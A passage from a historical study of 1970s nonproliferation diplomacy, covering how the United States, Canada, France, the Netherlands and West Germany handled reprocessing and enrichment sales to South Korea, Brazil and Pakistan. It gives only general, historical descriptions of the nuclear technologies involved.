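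The comparison with Japan caused particular resentment. American officials answered that Japan had a much larger nuclear programme, had made its plans years earlier, when reprocessing looked more economical, and was not on a military front line. According to *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon, 2008), files that the Korean foreign ministry released in 2008 record Sneider adding that Japan also opposed the Korean plant. Yet a Japanese diplomat seemed surprised when the State Department briefed him on the matter later that autumn.

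In October the deputy secretary of state, Robert Ingersoll, met the Korean ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon, who argued that the plant was too small to produce weapons material. Ingersoll replied that it could produce 20 kg a year. Hahm called the point "devastating" and conceded that Seoul might have to cancel if Washington insisted. But on 23 October Lho told Sneider that cancellation was impossible at that stage.

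Habib and Lord thought the Koreans expected the Americans to back down and were partly bluffing. They proposed repeating the request in Kissinger's name, with specific penalties. If Seoul went ahead, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for the $249 million in Kori-2 credits, refuse to let Korea reprocess American-supplied fuel, and reconsider future government cooperation on nuclear energy. The threat to the credits was credible because congressional committees had already warned that they would probably not approve them unless Seoul cancelled the plant.

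The penalties would not include breaking existing fuel contracts or stopping all private nuclear trade. The United States also offered help making low-enriched fuel, training for Korean scientists, enrichment and reprocessing services abroad, and support for a multinational reprocessing plant in East Asia. If Seoul still refused, the fallback was a five-year moratorium, which would let Park back down without formally cancelling the plant.

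Kissinger approved the tougher approach on 2 December and left the moratorium for later. Sneider saw the Korean prime minister on 8 December. Habib, who was visiting Seoul, met with Park and then followed up with his chief aide, Kim Chong-yom. Kim promised to consider the American position very carefully, according to a cable in the files of the US Department of State (1975).

The plan ruled out threats to the military alliance, but Sneider's talking points came close to making one. They included a warning that independent plutonium production "could seriously affect our political and security relationships", which South Korea could hardly ignore because it relied on American troops. According to the CIA report that Hayes and Moon describe, opponents of the weapons programme emerged within the Korean government in late 1975, and their most persuasive argument was the danger to the alliance.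 Hayes and Moon are somewhat cautious about this account because other historians place one of the supposed opponents at the centre of the programme.

By 14 January 1976 the deputy prime minister, Nam Duck-woo, had told Sneider that Seoul had come a long way towards reversing its position. He asked for more time and for assurances of American help, according to a US Department of State cable (1976). Sneider wanted the contract cancelled as soon as possible after a round of talks with officials from Washington. Choi and Lee argue that Park had been willing to give up the plant for some time and held out to get more in return. Nam's request fits that argument, but Seoul seems to have got little. Officials held two rounds of working-level talks on civil nuclear help, in February and June, and no revision of the restrictive American-Korean nuclear agreement followed.

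### Canada's reactor sale

Canada was negotiating to sell South Korea heavy-water power reactors, and after India's test it had to show that it would not repeat the mistake it had made with India. In January 1975 the Korean ambassador in Ottawa wrote to Park that the Canadian reactors could provide material for three to six nuclear weapons a year, though not if they were under international controls. The letter, which Yoon found in the Korean files, is unusually direct evidence that Korean officials were considering the reactors' military use.

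Canada tightened its terms in stages. It dropped talks on selling a research reactor of the type India had used, made ratification of the NPT a condition of the power reactor sale, and obtained a veto over reprocessing of the spent fuel. Members of the Canadian parliament were also asking about the French plant, but Habib and Lord reported in mid-November that Canada had not yet asked Seoul directly to give it up.

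Washington wanted Canada to go further. In *Your Meetings with the French and Canadian Ambassadors on Korean Reprocessing*, Lord and Miller (1975) proposed talking points asking Ottawa to make a parallel request and to consider using reactor sales or credits as leverage. Canada held back its nuclear agreement with Seoul while the dispute continued. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023), South Korea assured Canada in January that it was "not pursuing acquisition of the reprocessing facility", and the reactor sale went ahead the next day. Yoon dates the reactor agreement to 26 January.

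Canada therefore risked losing a large order but kept it. Canada itself refused to supply the research reactor, and so gave up that sale.

### What France did, and what it kept

French officials confirmed the negotiations with South Korea to the Americans in November 1974. The following year Bertrand Goldschmidt, France's representative on the IAEA board, told the Americans there was not much money in reprocessing sales. He said France would not object if South Korea cancelled, as long as Saint-Gobain recovered its termination costs. In the autumn France also promised not to hurry the contract.

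The Americans considered asking France to cancel, but only Habib's East Asia bureau was in favour. Other officials feared that the French would see the request as a confession of weakness, since the United States had far more influence in Seoul than France did. Under the talking points for 4 December, officials would simply tell the French ambassador about American efforts and the conclusion that South Korea had a secret weapons programme. If he asked whether the United States wanted France to cancel, they would say that it would welcome such a decision if France reached it "in its own interests".

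Choi and Lee believe that President Giscard delayed the sale and asked President Ford to make Seoul withdraw. On their account, Giscard wanted American missile technology and closer relations with Washington, but he could not openly cancel without a fight with the Gaullists and the CEA. A Korean official who met Saint-Gobain's representative in Japan between 10 and 12 December learned that Giscard was withholding approval because he doubted Korea's peaceful intentions. Choi and Lee conclude that South Korea gave up once it realised that France would not carry out the contract.

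The evidence for the delay is a Korean official's letter reporting what the company had told him, and the company might have preferred to blame the president. But a delay is consistent with what France had promised the Americans. It probably mattered, since Seoul had resisted in September and October partly because it believed other suppliers were available. The delay is less likely to have been decisive by itself, because in the same weeks the Americans were threatening the Kori-2 credits at the highest level so far and Canada was holding back a reactor.

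France lost little, though it is unclear whether anyone repaid Saint-Gobain's $4 million. Lodal and Elliott had found no acceptable way for the United States to repay it, since Congress would have seen a direct payment as "buying them off". They thought Washington would have to either make the Koreans absorb the cost or ignore the French demand and risk losing French cooperation in the suppliers' talks.

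French industrialists were also discussing the sale of two reactors to South Korea that autumn, a larger deal than the reprocessing plant. American officials worried that these could displace American reactors. The French reactors would also have provided spent fuel not subject to American or Canadian vetoes, but the United States told Paris that it had no objection to French reactor and fuel sales. French firms also kept some military business. After Washington opposed the sale of an American missile-propellant plant to South Korea's weapons agency, the agency bought the manufacturing technology from a French company.

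South Korea withdrew from the purchase mainly because of pressure from countries it depended on. France showed restraint by delaying, but it left Seoul to make the decision and perhaps to bear the cost. It was the United States and Canada that put substantial sales at risk, by making reactor business conditional on Korea's giving up the plant, though neither had to carry out the threat. The same pressure would have been much less effective on a customer with its own money, no American troops and another willing seller.

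### Weapons work after the contract ended

Kissinger agreed with the Canadian foreign minister, Allan MacEachen, that the allies had dealt the Korean plans a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. The allies had stopped the purchase, but Project 890 continued for most of 1976. According to the CIA, Park suspended it that December.

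Hayes and Moon attribute the suspension to several causes. American officials had warned Korean officials that the programme threatened the alliance itself, and the American military had delivered a threat to end support for Korea's nuclear power programme. Park had also seen the American military respond strongly after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers at Panmunjom in August. His weapons designers had performed poorly, which made the programme easier to give up.

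In January 1977 President Carter ordered plans for the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons from South Korea, which revived Park's original fear. Missile work resumed that September. By June 1978 the former warhead designers were working on conventional high explosives, which would be useful experience if the nuclear programme restarted. The CIA found no evidence that South Korea was then designing nuclear weapons, trying to obtain reprocessing technology, or stockpiling fissile material. It also reported no attempt to acquire enrichment technology, but noted that South Korea had bought lasers that might mark the start of a small programme to separate uranium isotopes.

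Some Korean planners still wanted to keep the nuclear option open, but the CIA judged that South Korea could now obtain a reprocessing plant only by building one, because the United States had blocked the foreign suppliers. The United States and Canada could still veto what South Korea did with its spent fuel. The country also had more to lose, with about $5 billion committed to light-water reactors, largely financed by the US Export-Import Bank. General Chun Doo-hwan, who took power in a coup after Park's assassination and wanted American recognition, scrapped what remained of the nuclear weapons and missile programmes in 1981.

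## The West German agreement with Brazil, 1975–1978

On 27 June 1975 Brazil and West Germany signed an agreement covering nearly every stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. The Ford administration objected mildly and mostly in private. President Carter campaigned openly against the deal, but Chancellor Helmut Schmidt refused to cancel it. South Korea had given up its French plant because it depended on American troops and credits. Brazil depended on the United States much less, and West Germany had far more money at stake than France had in Korea.

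### A complete fuel cycle for Brazil

Under the agreement, Brazil could acquire up to eight power reactors by 1990, plants for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, help prospecting for uranium, and training for its engineers. The first two reactors, Angra 2 and Angra 3, would stand on the coast of Rio de Janeiro state, beside one that Westinghouse was already building. West Germany would gain access to Brazilian uranium.

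The deal was West Germany's largest export deal up to that time. *Roots of Animosity* (Hilfrich 2014), a study of the dispute based mainly on German archives, values it at twelve billion marks, although the manuscript prints "twelve million" at one point. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra 2021) also gives twelve billion, but as the value expected over the long run. The figure was partly a forecast, since six of the eight reactors were still only planned.

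Brazil's military government had several reasons to want the whole fuel cycle. The country imported almost all its oil, and the American fuel stoppage of 1974 had left its future reactors without guaranteed supplies. Patti and Spektor (2020), in *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency*, find that Brazilian officials also saw nuclear technology as a way to raise the country's international standing. Brazil had refused to sign the NPT, and in 1967 its rulers had committed to keeping open the option of building a nuclear explosive. In *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State*, written shortly after the signing, Ambassador John Crimmins judged that Brazil wanted to be able to build a device soon after deciding to do so. He did not think it had decided yet.

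American companies could not match the West German offer. Early in 1975 the American engineering firm Bechtel offered Brazil reactors together with an enrichment plant, but the State Department said it would not permit the transfer. Crimmins reported that General Electric and Westinghouse expected no reactor contracts while the eight-reactor programme lasted. France also refused to share its enrichment method and instead offered reactors with fuel from a European plant. Both governments had withheld the technology Brazil most wanted, though American and French firms might have lost the business anyway, because Brazil wanted to rely less on the United States and liked the breadth of the West German offer.

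### The jet nozzle

Brazil had hoped to get gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium efficiently by spinning it as a gas. West Germany was developing them with Britain and the Netherlands through Urenco, a consortium the three countries had set up in 1970. (Bandarra wrongly lists the United States as a fourth founder.) No member could export the technology without the others' consent, and the British and Dutch refused to let it go to Brazil.

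Patti and Spektor also credit American pressure for the withdrawal of the centrifuge offer. But by their own dating, the West German government decided against exporting centrifuges in May 1974, and American officials did not learn of the negotiations until late August. The pressure may have confirmed the decision, but it probably did not prompt it. The West Germans did not immediately tell the Brazilians about the decision, and the talks moved ahead quickly between June and October.

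Bonn offered the jet nozzle instead, a method that E. W. Becker had developed at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre. The process starts with uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when heated. Its molecules are less than one per cent lighter when they contain uranium-235 rather than uranium-238. Operators add a much lighter gas, such as hydrogen, to make the uranium hexafluoride flow faster, and force the mixture through a narrow slit along a curved wall. As the stream rounds the curve, the heavier molecules move towards the outside. A sharp edge then divides the stream, and the inner part contains a slightly higher proportion of uranium-235. Each pass enriches the uranium very little, so a plant needs hundreds of stages in a row, with compressors that use a great deal of electricity.

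The nozzle enrichment process had never run on an industrial scale, and a plant in Brazil could help make it commercial. Bandarra counts this among West Germany's three main interests in the deal, though he says it became one only after centrifuges were ruled out. He adds that the Paris accords of 1954 barred West Germany from enriching uranium on its own territory. The ban cannot have been as firm as he implies, because in 1978 Schmidt concluded that the country needed its own enrichment plant.

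West German officials also argued that the nozzle's inefficiency limited the risk of proliferation. Peter Hermes, the Foreign Office official who led the negotiations, thought such an inefficient process would be difficult to use for military purposes. Others said the product would contain less than 40 per cent uranium-235, too little for a bomb. South Africa, which obtained a licence for the process in 1974, later adapted it to produce weapons-grade uranium, according to Patti and Spektor. The officials' argument also applied only to enrichment, and the agreement included a reprocessing plant that would have given Brazil plutonium.

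Brazilian participants later disagreed about why they had accepted an unproven method. *US Diplomatic Efforts Stalled Brazil's Nuclear Program in 1970s*, a Wilson Center summary of documents and interviews, reports that the negotiators may not have understood the technical issues. Rex Nazareth, a former head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, said Brazil had no alternative once centrifuges were ruled out.

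### Jobs, exports and coalition politics

Schmidt became chancellor in 1974, after Willy Brandt resigned. He led a coalition of Social Democrats and Free Democrats during an economic crisis, and the trade unions, his party's traditional base, were growing discontented. Bandarra argues that the Brazilian deal mainly served domestic purposes, since it promised jobs to the unions and orders to an industry that supported the coalition. The government expected more than 100,000 new jobs over fifteen years, but that figure may be unreliable because Bandarra's source is a letter from the nuclear industry's own technical society.

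The West German nuclear industry needed exports. The reactor builder Kraftwerk Union was severely short of cash, and Hermes said that domestic demand accounted for only 40 per cent of the industry's business. Protesters were opposing a planned power station at Wyhl, in the south-west, and the anti-nuclear movement was growing. Abroad, the Soviet bloc was closed to Western firms and most Western industrial countries had their own nuclear industries, so the most important prospects were Brazil, Iran and South Africa. In March 1977 Schmidt showed the American secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, figures for the jobs that West Germany would lose without the deal, and said, "For me personally, this aspect is extraordinarily important."

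Commercial interest also affected how West Germans understood American objections. In March 1975 Hermes warned that if Bonn delayed, it might lose the contract and the Americans might "ultimately step in". This suspicion had some basis in Bechtel's offer, but it was wrong about American policy, because the State Department had refused to let Bechtel sell the technology in dispute.

### The argument over safeguards

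Bonn based its legal case first on Article IV of the NPT, which promised nuclear trade. West Germany had ratified the treaty only in May 1975, and had joined mainly because it guaranteed civil use and exports. Brazil was not a member and had no rights under Article IV, but the treaty allowed the sale under safeguards. After the agreement with Brazil was signed, West German ministers also argued that contracts must be kept, and that cancelling this one would make developing countries feel that the nuclear powers were discriminating against them. Foreign Minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher called the American approach "technological colonialism".

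The best argument for the deal was that it brought Brazil under inspection. In February 1976 the two countries signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covered the plants and material West Germany supplied, and the technology that came with them. Schmidt told American journalists that Brazil had accepted "even greater duties toward nonproliferation" than treaty members had. This was true in some respects, such as the limits on re-exporting what Brazil had bought, but false in the most important one, because Brazil had not accepted full-scope safeguards and could still run uninspected plants of its own.

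Fred Iklé, the American arms control director, had doubted in March 1975 that inspection would be enough. According to the State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, he told the West German ambassador, Berndt von Staden, that the IAEA had too few inspectors and that reprocessing plants would be especially hard to inspect. He also questioned Brazil's motives, since the United States had more than fifty reactors and no reprocessing plant in operation. Bonn had just told him that it planned no controls on plutonium beyond IAEA safeguards, except that re-exports would require its consent. American officials argued in a later meeting that the sale would set a precedent and pre-empt the suppliers' talks in London, according to *Telegram 69772 From the Department of State to the Embassy*.

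The Carter administration stressed that Brazil could learn from the German plants and build copies for military use, and cited India as the precedent. Bonn answered that safeguards would follow the technology, so copies would be inspected too. Those safeguards would not cover a plant that Brazil might build with knowledge from elsewhere. They also depended on Brazil continuing to honour the agreement. Kissinger and his adviser Helmut Sonnenfeldt had objected in 1976 that the arrangements contained no sanctions if Brazil threw out its German partner.

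Some West German diplomats shared these doubts. In February 1975 Hellmuth Roth, the Foreign Office's disarmament specialist, wrote a memorandum saying that the safeguards were weak, but the draft for the cabinet followed Hermes's favourable advice. Roth wrote again before the signing and demanded that Genscher see the paper. He called it a "self-delusion" to think that the deal was compatible with non-proliferation. Genscher suggested consultations, which never took place, and in November officials shelved the memorandum as "no longer urgent".

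In July 1975 Günter van Well, the head of the Foreign Office's political section, recommended a pause in further deals until the London suppliers had agreed on their guidelines. He advised in particular against an agreement then under discussion with Iran. That November Schmidt told the Shah that West Germany would be guided only by its own interests and not by the suppliers' conference, which went far beyond the position the Foreign Office had prepared for him. Bandarra, following the historian William Gray, describes the Foreign Office as favouring restrictions, which the economics and research ministries opposed. But Hilfrich's evidence shows that the Foreign Office was divided, and that in 1975 its trade officials prevailed over its political ones.

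### Mixed signals from Ford and Kissinger

Iklé asked the West German government in early March 1975 to delay the agreement until the suppliers had settled on common rules, and the deputy secretary of state, Robert Ingersoll, asked again some weeks later. The government replied that the "legitimate interests of our nuclear industry" did not allow further delay, but it negotiated the safeguards agreement with the IAEA in response to American concerns.

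The most senior Americans said little about the deal. When West German leaders visited Washington in mid-June, President Ford did not raise it, and Kissinger only suggested how both sides should present it to the press. Congress and the newspapers were much more hostile. Senator John Pastore, who co-chaired the congressional atomic energy committee, said that the sale would make a "mockery of the Monroe Doctrine", the old American policy of keeping European powers out of the western hemisphere. Kissinger was angry with his officials for trying to stop the sale and leaking the story. "We are not a nonproliferation agency," he told them, and he later apologised to the Brazilians.

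Kissinger wanted to keep Brazil as a strong regional ally. A West German newspaper also reported that he expected "Paris would step in" if the deal fell through. France had refused to give Brazil its enrichment technology, so this was a doubtful argument for allowing the enrichment part of the sale. It was more plausible for reprocessing, since French firms had agreed to supply reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

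By 1976 Kissinger was more worried, partly because Carter and Congress had taken up the issue. In May he told Genscher that he liked regional reprocessing less and less, adding, "Maybe we shouldn't sell any." He asked for a moratorium on further sensitive exports but conceded that he would not act against the Brazilian agreement. That autumn he called such exports a "true concern" of his government, yet still described the Brazilian and Iranian deals as "quite reasonable".

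West German officials interpreted this selectively. In their record of the May meeting, they emphasised Kissinger's warnings about Congress, although the American record shows that he also expressed his own doubts. Schmidt had already claimed in public in October 1975 that Washington had never protested, and his ambassador had to tell him afterwards that this was wrong.

Accounts differ on how tough the Ford administration became. Perosa Junior, in *A política estadunidense de não proliferação nuclear e o governo Geisel*, sees a change from leniency to confrontation. The Wilson Center gives this view some support, reporting that American officials pressed the European supply agency to stop sending special nuclear material to Brazil. But Brazil's foreign minister, Antônio Azeredo da Silveira, wrote in January 1977 that Ford had been critical without giving the matter the highest priority (*Memorandum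 from Brazilian Foreign Minister Silveira to President Geisel*). He was comparing Ford with Carter, who had made it one of his main concerns after ten days in office.

### From Mondale's visit to the blueprints

During the election campaign, Carter had called for an end to West Germany's sale of a reprocessing plant to Brazil and France's sale of one to Pakistan. In late November 1976, Vice President-elect Walter Mondale privately asked Schmidt not to carry out the agreement before the inauguration. Schmidt decided to wait. He insisted that West German industry had every right to proceed, but acknowledged that "political considerations" could force his government to give way. The immediate question was whether to send Brazil the blueprints for a pilot reprocessing plant.

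Mondale visited Bonn in late January 1977. Schmidt asked him to keep their talks confidential, but American newspapers soon reported that the chancellor had agreed to look for ways to change the treaty. Vance then said at a news conference that the administration wanted to make the enrichment and reprocessing plants unnecessary. The leaks angered Schmidt. In Hilfrich's view, they also created a false impression that the West German government was preparing alternatives, when it thought there was nothing to negotiate.

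Hermes went to Washington in February with no authority to renegotiate or suspend the deal. Before his first meetings with the new administration, he had objected to a colleague's suggestion that Bonn could delay the blueprints. He had also rejected an American alternative that interested Genscher, under which the United States would guarantee Brazil enriched uranium so that it would not need its own plants. In Washington he told Warren Christopher, Vance's deputy, that American deliveries had been unreliable and would compete with uranium Brazil was due to buy from Urenco.

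Joseph Nye argued that the NPT was no longer enough to prevent proliferation, and proposed that all suppliers stop exporting reprocessing technology while they studied the problem. Christopher answered the complaint about discrimination by saying that the United States would accept discrimination if it prevented a nuclear catastrophe. When he said that Brazil could use civil technology to build a bomb, Hermes replied, "India was supplied by others." Hermes was criticizing the United States, but he was also conceding that civil technology could lead to a bomb. Christopher warned of "highly unwelcome consequences" if Bonn sent the blueprints without further consultation. Von Staden, who had attended the talks, then wrote personally to Genscher to recommend more flexibility, including three-way talks with Brazil.

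Brazil had no interest in the fuel guarantee either. Silveira told President Ernesto Geisel that it would leave the country permanently dependent after huge investments, with no way to know what conditions suppliers might later impose. He also refused to accept a lower status for Brazil than for countries such as Canada, Argentina and Japan, which had their own nuclear technology. He recommended a polite reply so that Carter would not lose face and harden his position. Brzezinski told Carter in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* that private contacts suggested Brazil was somewhat willing to negotiate. Silveira's advice suggests that Brazil was more flexible about the manner of the talks than about the agreement itself.

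In March the Soviet ambassador, Valentin Falin, told Hermes that Moscow shared the American objections. The Wilson Center's *Brazilian Embassy Cable, Brazilian Ambassador to Bonn Reports on Soviet Pressure* (1977) relays a *Der Spiegel* article reporting that both superpowers opposed the enrichment and reprocessing plants but not the reactors. According to the magazine, Bonn hoped to gain time by delivering the blueprints a little late, so that Schmidt could try to win Carter over at their first meeting in May.

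But waiting was becoming difficult, because the Brazilians had reacted harshly to the delay and politicians of all West German parties resented the American pressure, even those who saw merit in the American case. On 23 March a new council of officials, members of parliament and industry representatives left the timing to Schmidt. Carter was then preparing a statement on nuclear policy and asked for West German comments within seventy-two hours. Schmidt took this as an ultimatum. On 31 March he told Vance that he would "lose face in front of parliament and our industry" if he did not carry out the treaty. He approved the blueprints and said they should go to Brazil before Carter spoke. *The FRG-Brazil Nuclear Sale*, a CIA paper dated 4 April 1977, reported that both governments were still reacting negatively to American efforts to change the agreement.

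In a conciliatory statement on 7 April, Carter said that the United States was not trying to impose its will on countries such as West Germany. A week later he wrote to Schmidt, proposing to suspend the argument until they could meet. They met in May at the economic summit in London, which Bandarra mistakes for a meeting of the London suppliers' group. Schmidt said afterwards that the atmosphere between them was "as good as cleared".

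The United States could have applied stronger pressure by withholding nuclear fuel, but Sonnenfeldt had warned in March 1976 that cutting off fuel to coerce the allies "would mean the death knell for NATO". Such a threat to West Germany would have endangered the alliance that American policy depended on. This probably explains much of the difference from the Korean case, in which Washington could threaten South Korea's reactor credits without risking its position in Europe.

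### The renunciation of June 1977

In mid-June 1977 the West German government announced that it would export no more reprocessing plants or technology. Schmidt assured Carter that the decision would not affect existing contracts, which left the Brazilian agreement intact. According to Hilfrich, the promise did not cover enrichment.

The known loss was the planned agreement with Iran, which had included reprocessing technology and which Bonn now quietly dropped. Hilfrich gives no value for it, but the loss was significant because West German officials had regarded the Brazilian deal as a model for sales to other developing countries, and Iran was next in line. The government kept its contract with Brazil but gave up the chance to repeat the most controversial part of that deal.

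French as well as American pressure contributed to the announcement. France had declared a similar halt six months earlier and was urging West Germany to follow. In May Giscard told Schmidt that France did not want to become an accomplice if reprocessing technology of French origin reached Brazil. Some historians think French pressure counted for more than American.

The allies continued to press for changes to the Brazilian agreement itself. Carter repeated his opposition during a visit to Brazil in March 1978. In July the British foreign secretary, David Owen, told Genscher he thought the sale of reprocessing technology was wrong and suggested that Bonn reconsider it, but Genscher declined. Later that year Giscard claimed to have evidence that Brazil wanted to build a bomb, but this did not change Bonn's position either.

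### Dutch conditions on the fuel

Brazil's new reactors would need enriched uranium before the nozzle plant could produce any, and Bonn planned to get it from Urenco. In October 1976 the consortium's governments signed an agreement to supply Brazil. Two months later the Dutch government went back on the agreement and asked for stricter terms. It wanted Brazil to join the NPT, and argued that even under safeguards Brazil could use a reprocessing plant to make a crude explosive.

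The Dutch foreign minister, Max van der Stoel, said that his country did not want even an indirect part in the German-Brazilian deal. His government also had commercial worries about the enrichment plant it was trying to build at Almelo. No private firm had been willing to bid in the first round, and the government feared that the United States might retaliate against the project if Urenco supplied Brazil. It proposed allowing the export only once the plant was ready.

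The negotiations came to focus on the plutonium that Brazil might separate from the fuel. The IAEA's statute provided for international control of plutonium stocks, but no such system existed yet. Brazil refused to host a store outside its own law and control. In 1978 the three Urenco governments agreed that the plutonium would stay in Brazil under West German supervision and IAEA safeguards. Britain and the Netherlands could visit the store on request. Brazil could export reprocessed material only with West German consent and after notifying the IAEA, and West Germany would tell the Dutch about any movements. Schmidt had urged the Dutch to compromise, warning that Brazil might turn to the United States or France when its commitment to Urenco expired at the end of March 1978.

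This was a case of conditioning, because the Dutch used their veto to obtain stricter terms and Urenco kept its customer. The storage terms that Bandarra describes went beyond what Bonn had asked of Brazil in 1975, when it planned no special controls on plutonium. Hilfrich, however, concludes that all the Dutch achieved was to harden the West German position. Schmidt was certainly furious, and said he would not let the Dutch parliament reduce his country to a "third-rate" one.

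### What Brazil got

In February 1978 Geisel and his nuclear advisers discussed delays at Angra, rising costs and their dissatisfaction with the jet nozzle. According to the Wilson Center, both Geisel and Silveira admitted that Brazil might join the NPT, which its government had always rejected, if that was what it took to get centrifuges. An offer of better technology in return for full-scope safeguards might have achieved more than the American offer of fuel. But it would also have spread a more dangerous technology, which Urenco's members had already refused to do.

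By the end of the decade cooperation had almost stopped. Angra 2 began operating only in 2000, after long renegotiation. Forty-five years after the signing, Bandarra found that Angra 2 was still the only one of the eight reactors that the partners had completed, and that nobody had yet shown the jet nozzle to be commercially viable. Angra 3 had been under construction for decades. The blueprints that Schmidt released never led to a working reprocessing plant. Neither government cancelled the agreement, which in Hilfrich's phrase "remained on the books".

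Hilfrich attributes the failure to Brazil's financial difficulties, which were unrelated to the dispute. The Wilson Center also mentions technical problems, foreign pressure and declining support for nuclear power in Bonn. These explanations apply to different parts of the deal. The Urenco partners' veto, backed by the United States, had left Brazil with an enrichment method that proved impractical. No supplier stopped Brazil from buying the other reactors, which probably made up most of the twelve billion marks, so West Germany lost most of that business for reasons other than restraint. Kraftwerk Union even gained an order because of the American law of 1978. The law's full-scope safeguards condition held up replacement fuel for Angra 1, the Westinghouse reactor, so Brazil bought the fuel from Kraftwerk Union instead.

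In 1978 Brazil also began a secret nuclear programme, outside safeguards, to develop its own enrichment process, a nuclear-powered submarine and nuclear explosives. It bought material and know-how abroad and made cooperation agreements with countries including Iraq, China and Argentina. The Wilson Center's researchers argue that the restrictions on the West German deal helped cause the programme, because safeguards limited what Brazilian scientists could do with German technology and the nozzle process gave them no practical way to enrich uranium. A former adviser to Brazil's National Security Council likewise said that foreign obstacles had led Geisel to authorise the programme.

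The restrictions may have changed Brazil's methods more than its aims, because its rulers had wanted to keep the option of a nuclear explosive since 1967. After the secret programme became public, critics in West Germany accused Brazil of misusing German technology. Bandarra points out that the secret programme had separate institutions and a separate budget from the civil one. If the two stayed separate, the safeguards on the German plants worked, but they could not cover the secret programme, which mattered most. Full-scope safeguards would have covered it, but West Germany had not made them a condition of the sale.

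## France and the reprocessing plant for Pakistan, 1974–1978

Of the three reprocessing sales that most worried Washington, only the one to Pakistan ended because the supplier went back on a signed contract. France defended the sale for most of 1976. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing then looked for a way out of the contract. He first hoped that Pakistan would withdraw, and later proposed a different kind of plant. In 1978 he ended French help but refused to announce it.

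### The contract and its safeguards

Pakistan lost a war with India in 1971. Its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons, and in 1973 his government began negotiating for a French reprocessing plant, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a guide to declassified American documents. Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles (SGN), which also won the South Korean order, signed a contract with Pakistan's atomic energy commission in October 1974, five months after India's nuclear test, to supply a plant at Chashma in Punjab province. Sarkar's *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (2019) dates the contract to December 1974.

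The civil case for the plant was weak. Pakistan's only power reactor, KANUPP, was a small Canadian-built heavy-water reactor at Karachi that ran on natural uranium and did not need recovered plutonium. In April 1978 the CIA judged that the Chashma plant was the right size to handle KANUPP's spent fuel if Pakistan ran the reactor to make as much weapons-grade plutonium as possible. That would mean removing the fuel early, before less suitable isotopes of plutonium built up, so the reactor would use more fuel each year. KANUPP was under IAEA safeguards, but the CIA thought Pakistan might manage to divert some of its fuel.

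France and Pakistan signed a cooperation agreement for the plant on 17 March 1976, and a safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect the next day. In the safeguards agreement, published as the IAEA's *Texte de l'Accord de garanties du 18 mars 1976* (1976), Pakistan promised, as France had asked, not to use the plant, or any plutonium from it, for nuclear weapons, other military purposes or any other nuclear explosive.

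The promise extended to any other reprocessing plant that Pakistan might design, build or run with French know-how. For a period that the two governments would set, the IAEA would presume that any Pakistani plant using solvent extraction was a copy. The London suppliers' guidelines had a similar rule but counted only data in physical form as technology, whereas the agreement with Pakistan covered technical information in any form, provided that France had designated it and it was not already public.

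Even so, these were project safeguards, so Pakistan could build an enrichment plant without French help and keep inspectors out. If it broke the agreement, the IAEA's board could order it to stop and then apply the penalties in the agency's statute, but by then Pakistan might already have the plutonium.

### Kissinger's objections

American intelligence thought the plant could let Pakistan build a bomb much sooner. In August 1974 it estimated that Pakistan would not have nuclear weapons before 1980. In December 1975 it concluded that Pakistan could have a plutonium device as early as 1978 if it had a reprocessing plant.

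The United States approached the buyer first. In February 1976 Joseph Sisco, the under secretary of state for political affairs, summoned the Pakistani ambassador, Yaqub Khan. According to the State Department's *Approach to Pakistan Concerning Sensitive Nuclear Facilities*, Sisco asked Pakistan to reconsider buying both the French plant and a West German heavy-water plant. He also reminded the ambassador of Bhutto's 1975 assurance that Pakistan would not move towards a nuclear explosive.

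Kissinger then wrote to the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues. The State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976) summarises his reply of 16 March 1976. Sauvagnargues argued that the sale complied with the principles agreed in London and saw "no reasons not to sign the requisite agreements on the scheduled dates". The agreements were signed on 17 March.

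Sauvagnargues had a good case that the sale broke no rule the suppliers had agreed on. The London text prohibited no particular sale and, as Kissinger had promised, did not cover existing contracts. France had also obtained the safeguards that the text required. Kissinger could still argue that the sale was dangerous.

Giscard defended the sale on American television in May, telling NBC that it had "all possible guarantees" against military use and that such plants normally produced fuel for electricity, as Dawn reported at the time.

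By September 1975 the French government had privately told the Americans that it would not cancel the contract but would not oppose their efforts to make Pakistan withdraw. According to Sarkar, France preferred this because if Pakistan ended the contract, the French nuclear industry could not demand compensation from its own government, and Giscard's opponents could not accuse him of giving in to Washington. The same approach worked in South Korea a few months later.

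American pressure was harder to use on Pakistan, which had no American garrison to lose and was not waiting for American reactor loans. Publicity made it harder still. In August 1976 Kissinger visited France and Pakistan, and the French press attacked him for interfering in French exports. The prime minister, Jacques Chirac, publicly refused to discuss the contract with Washington, calling it a matter of national sovereignty. Indian diplomats in Washington thought the visit had also made it harder for Bhutto to compromise, because giving up the plant after insisting on it so often would now look like "abject surrender".

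### Giscard takes control of nuclear exports

The French atomic energy commission, the CEA, had a near monopoly over nuclear export policy when Giscard took office in 1974, and it favoured exports for commercial reasons. Chirac's Gaullists, who had supported Giscard's election, also had a strategic argument for exports. They thought that more nuclear-armed countries would weaken the superpowers' dominance and give middle powers such as France more room to manoeuvre.

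Chirac resigned in late August 1976. Giscard replaced him with a loyal supporter, Raymond Barre, and the new foreign minister, Louis de Guiringaud, was more committed to non-proliferation than Sauvagnargues had been. Soon afterwards Giscard set up and chaired a council on foreign nuclear policy, the Conseil de politique nucléaire extérieure. The CEA now needed the council's approval for its activities abroad, including the technology it promised to foreign customers and the loans that went with it.

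Sarkar finds that the council reduced the CEA's power but did not end its influence. The foreign ministry had few experts of its own, so it often asked the CEA whether an export was dangerous, even though the CEA's senior figures wanted to export. One of them told the ministry that anyone could do reprocessing, which played down what the Chashma plant would add to Pakistan's abilities.

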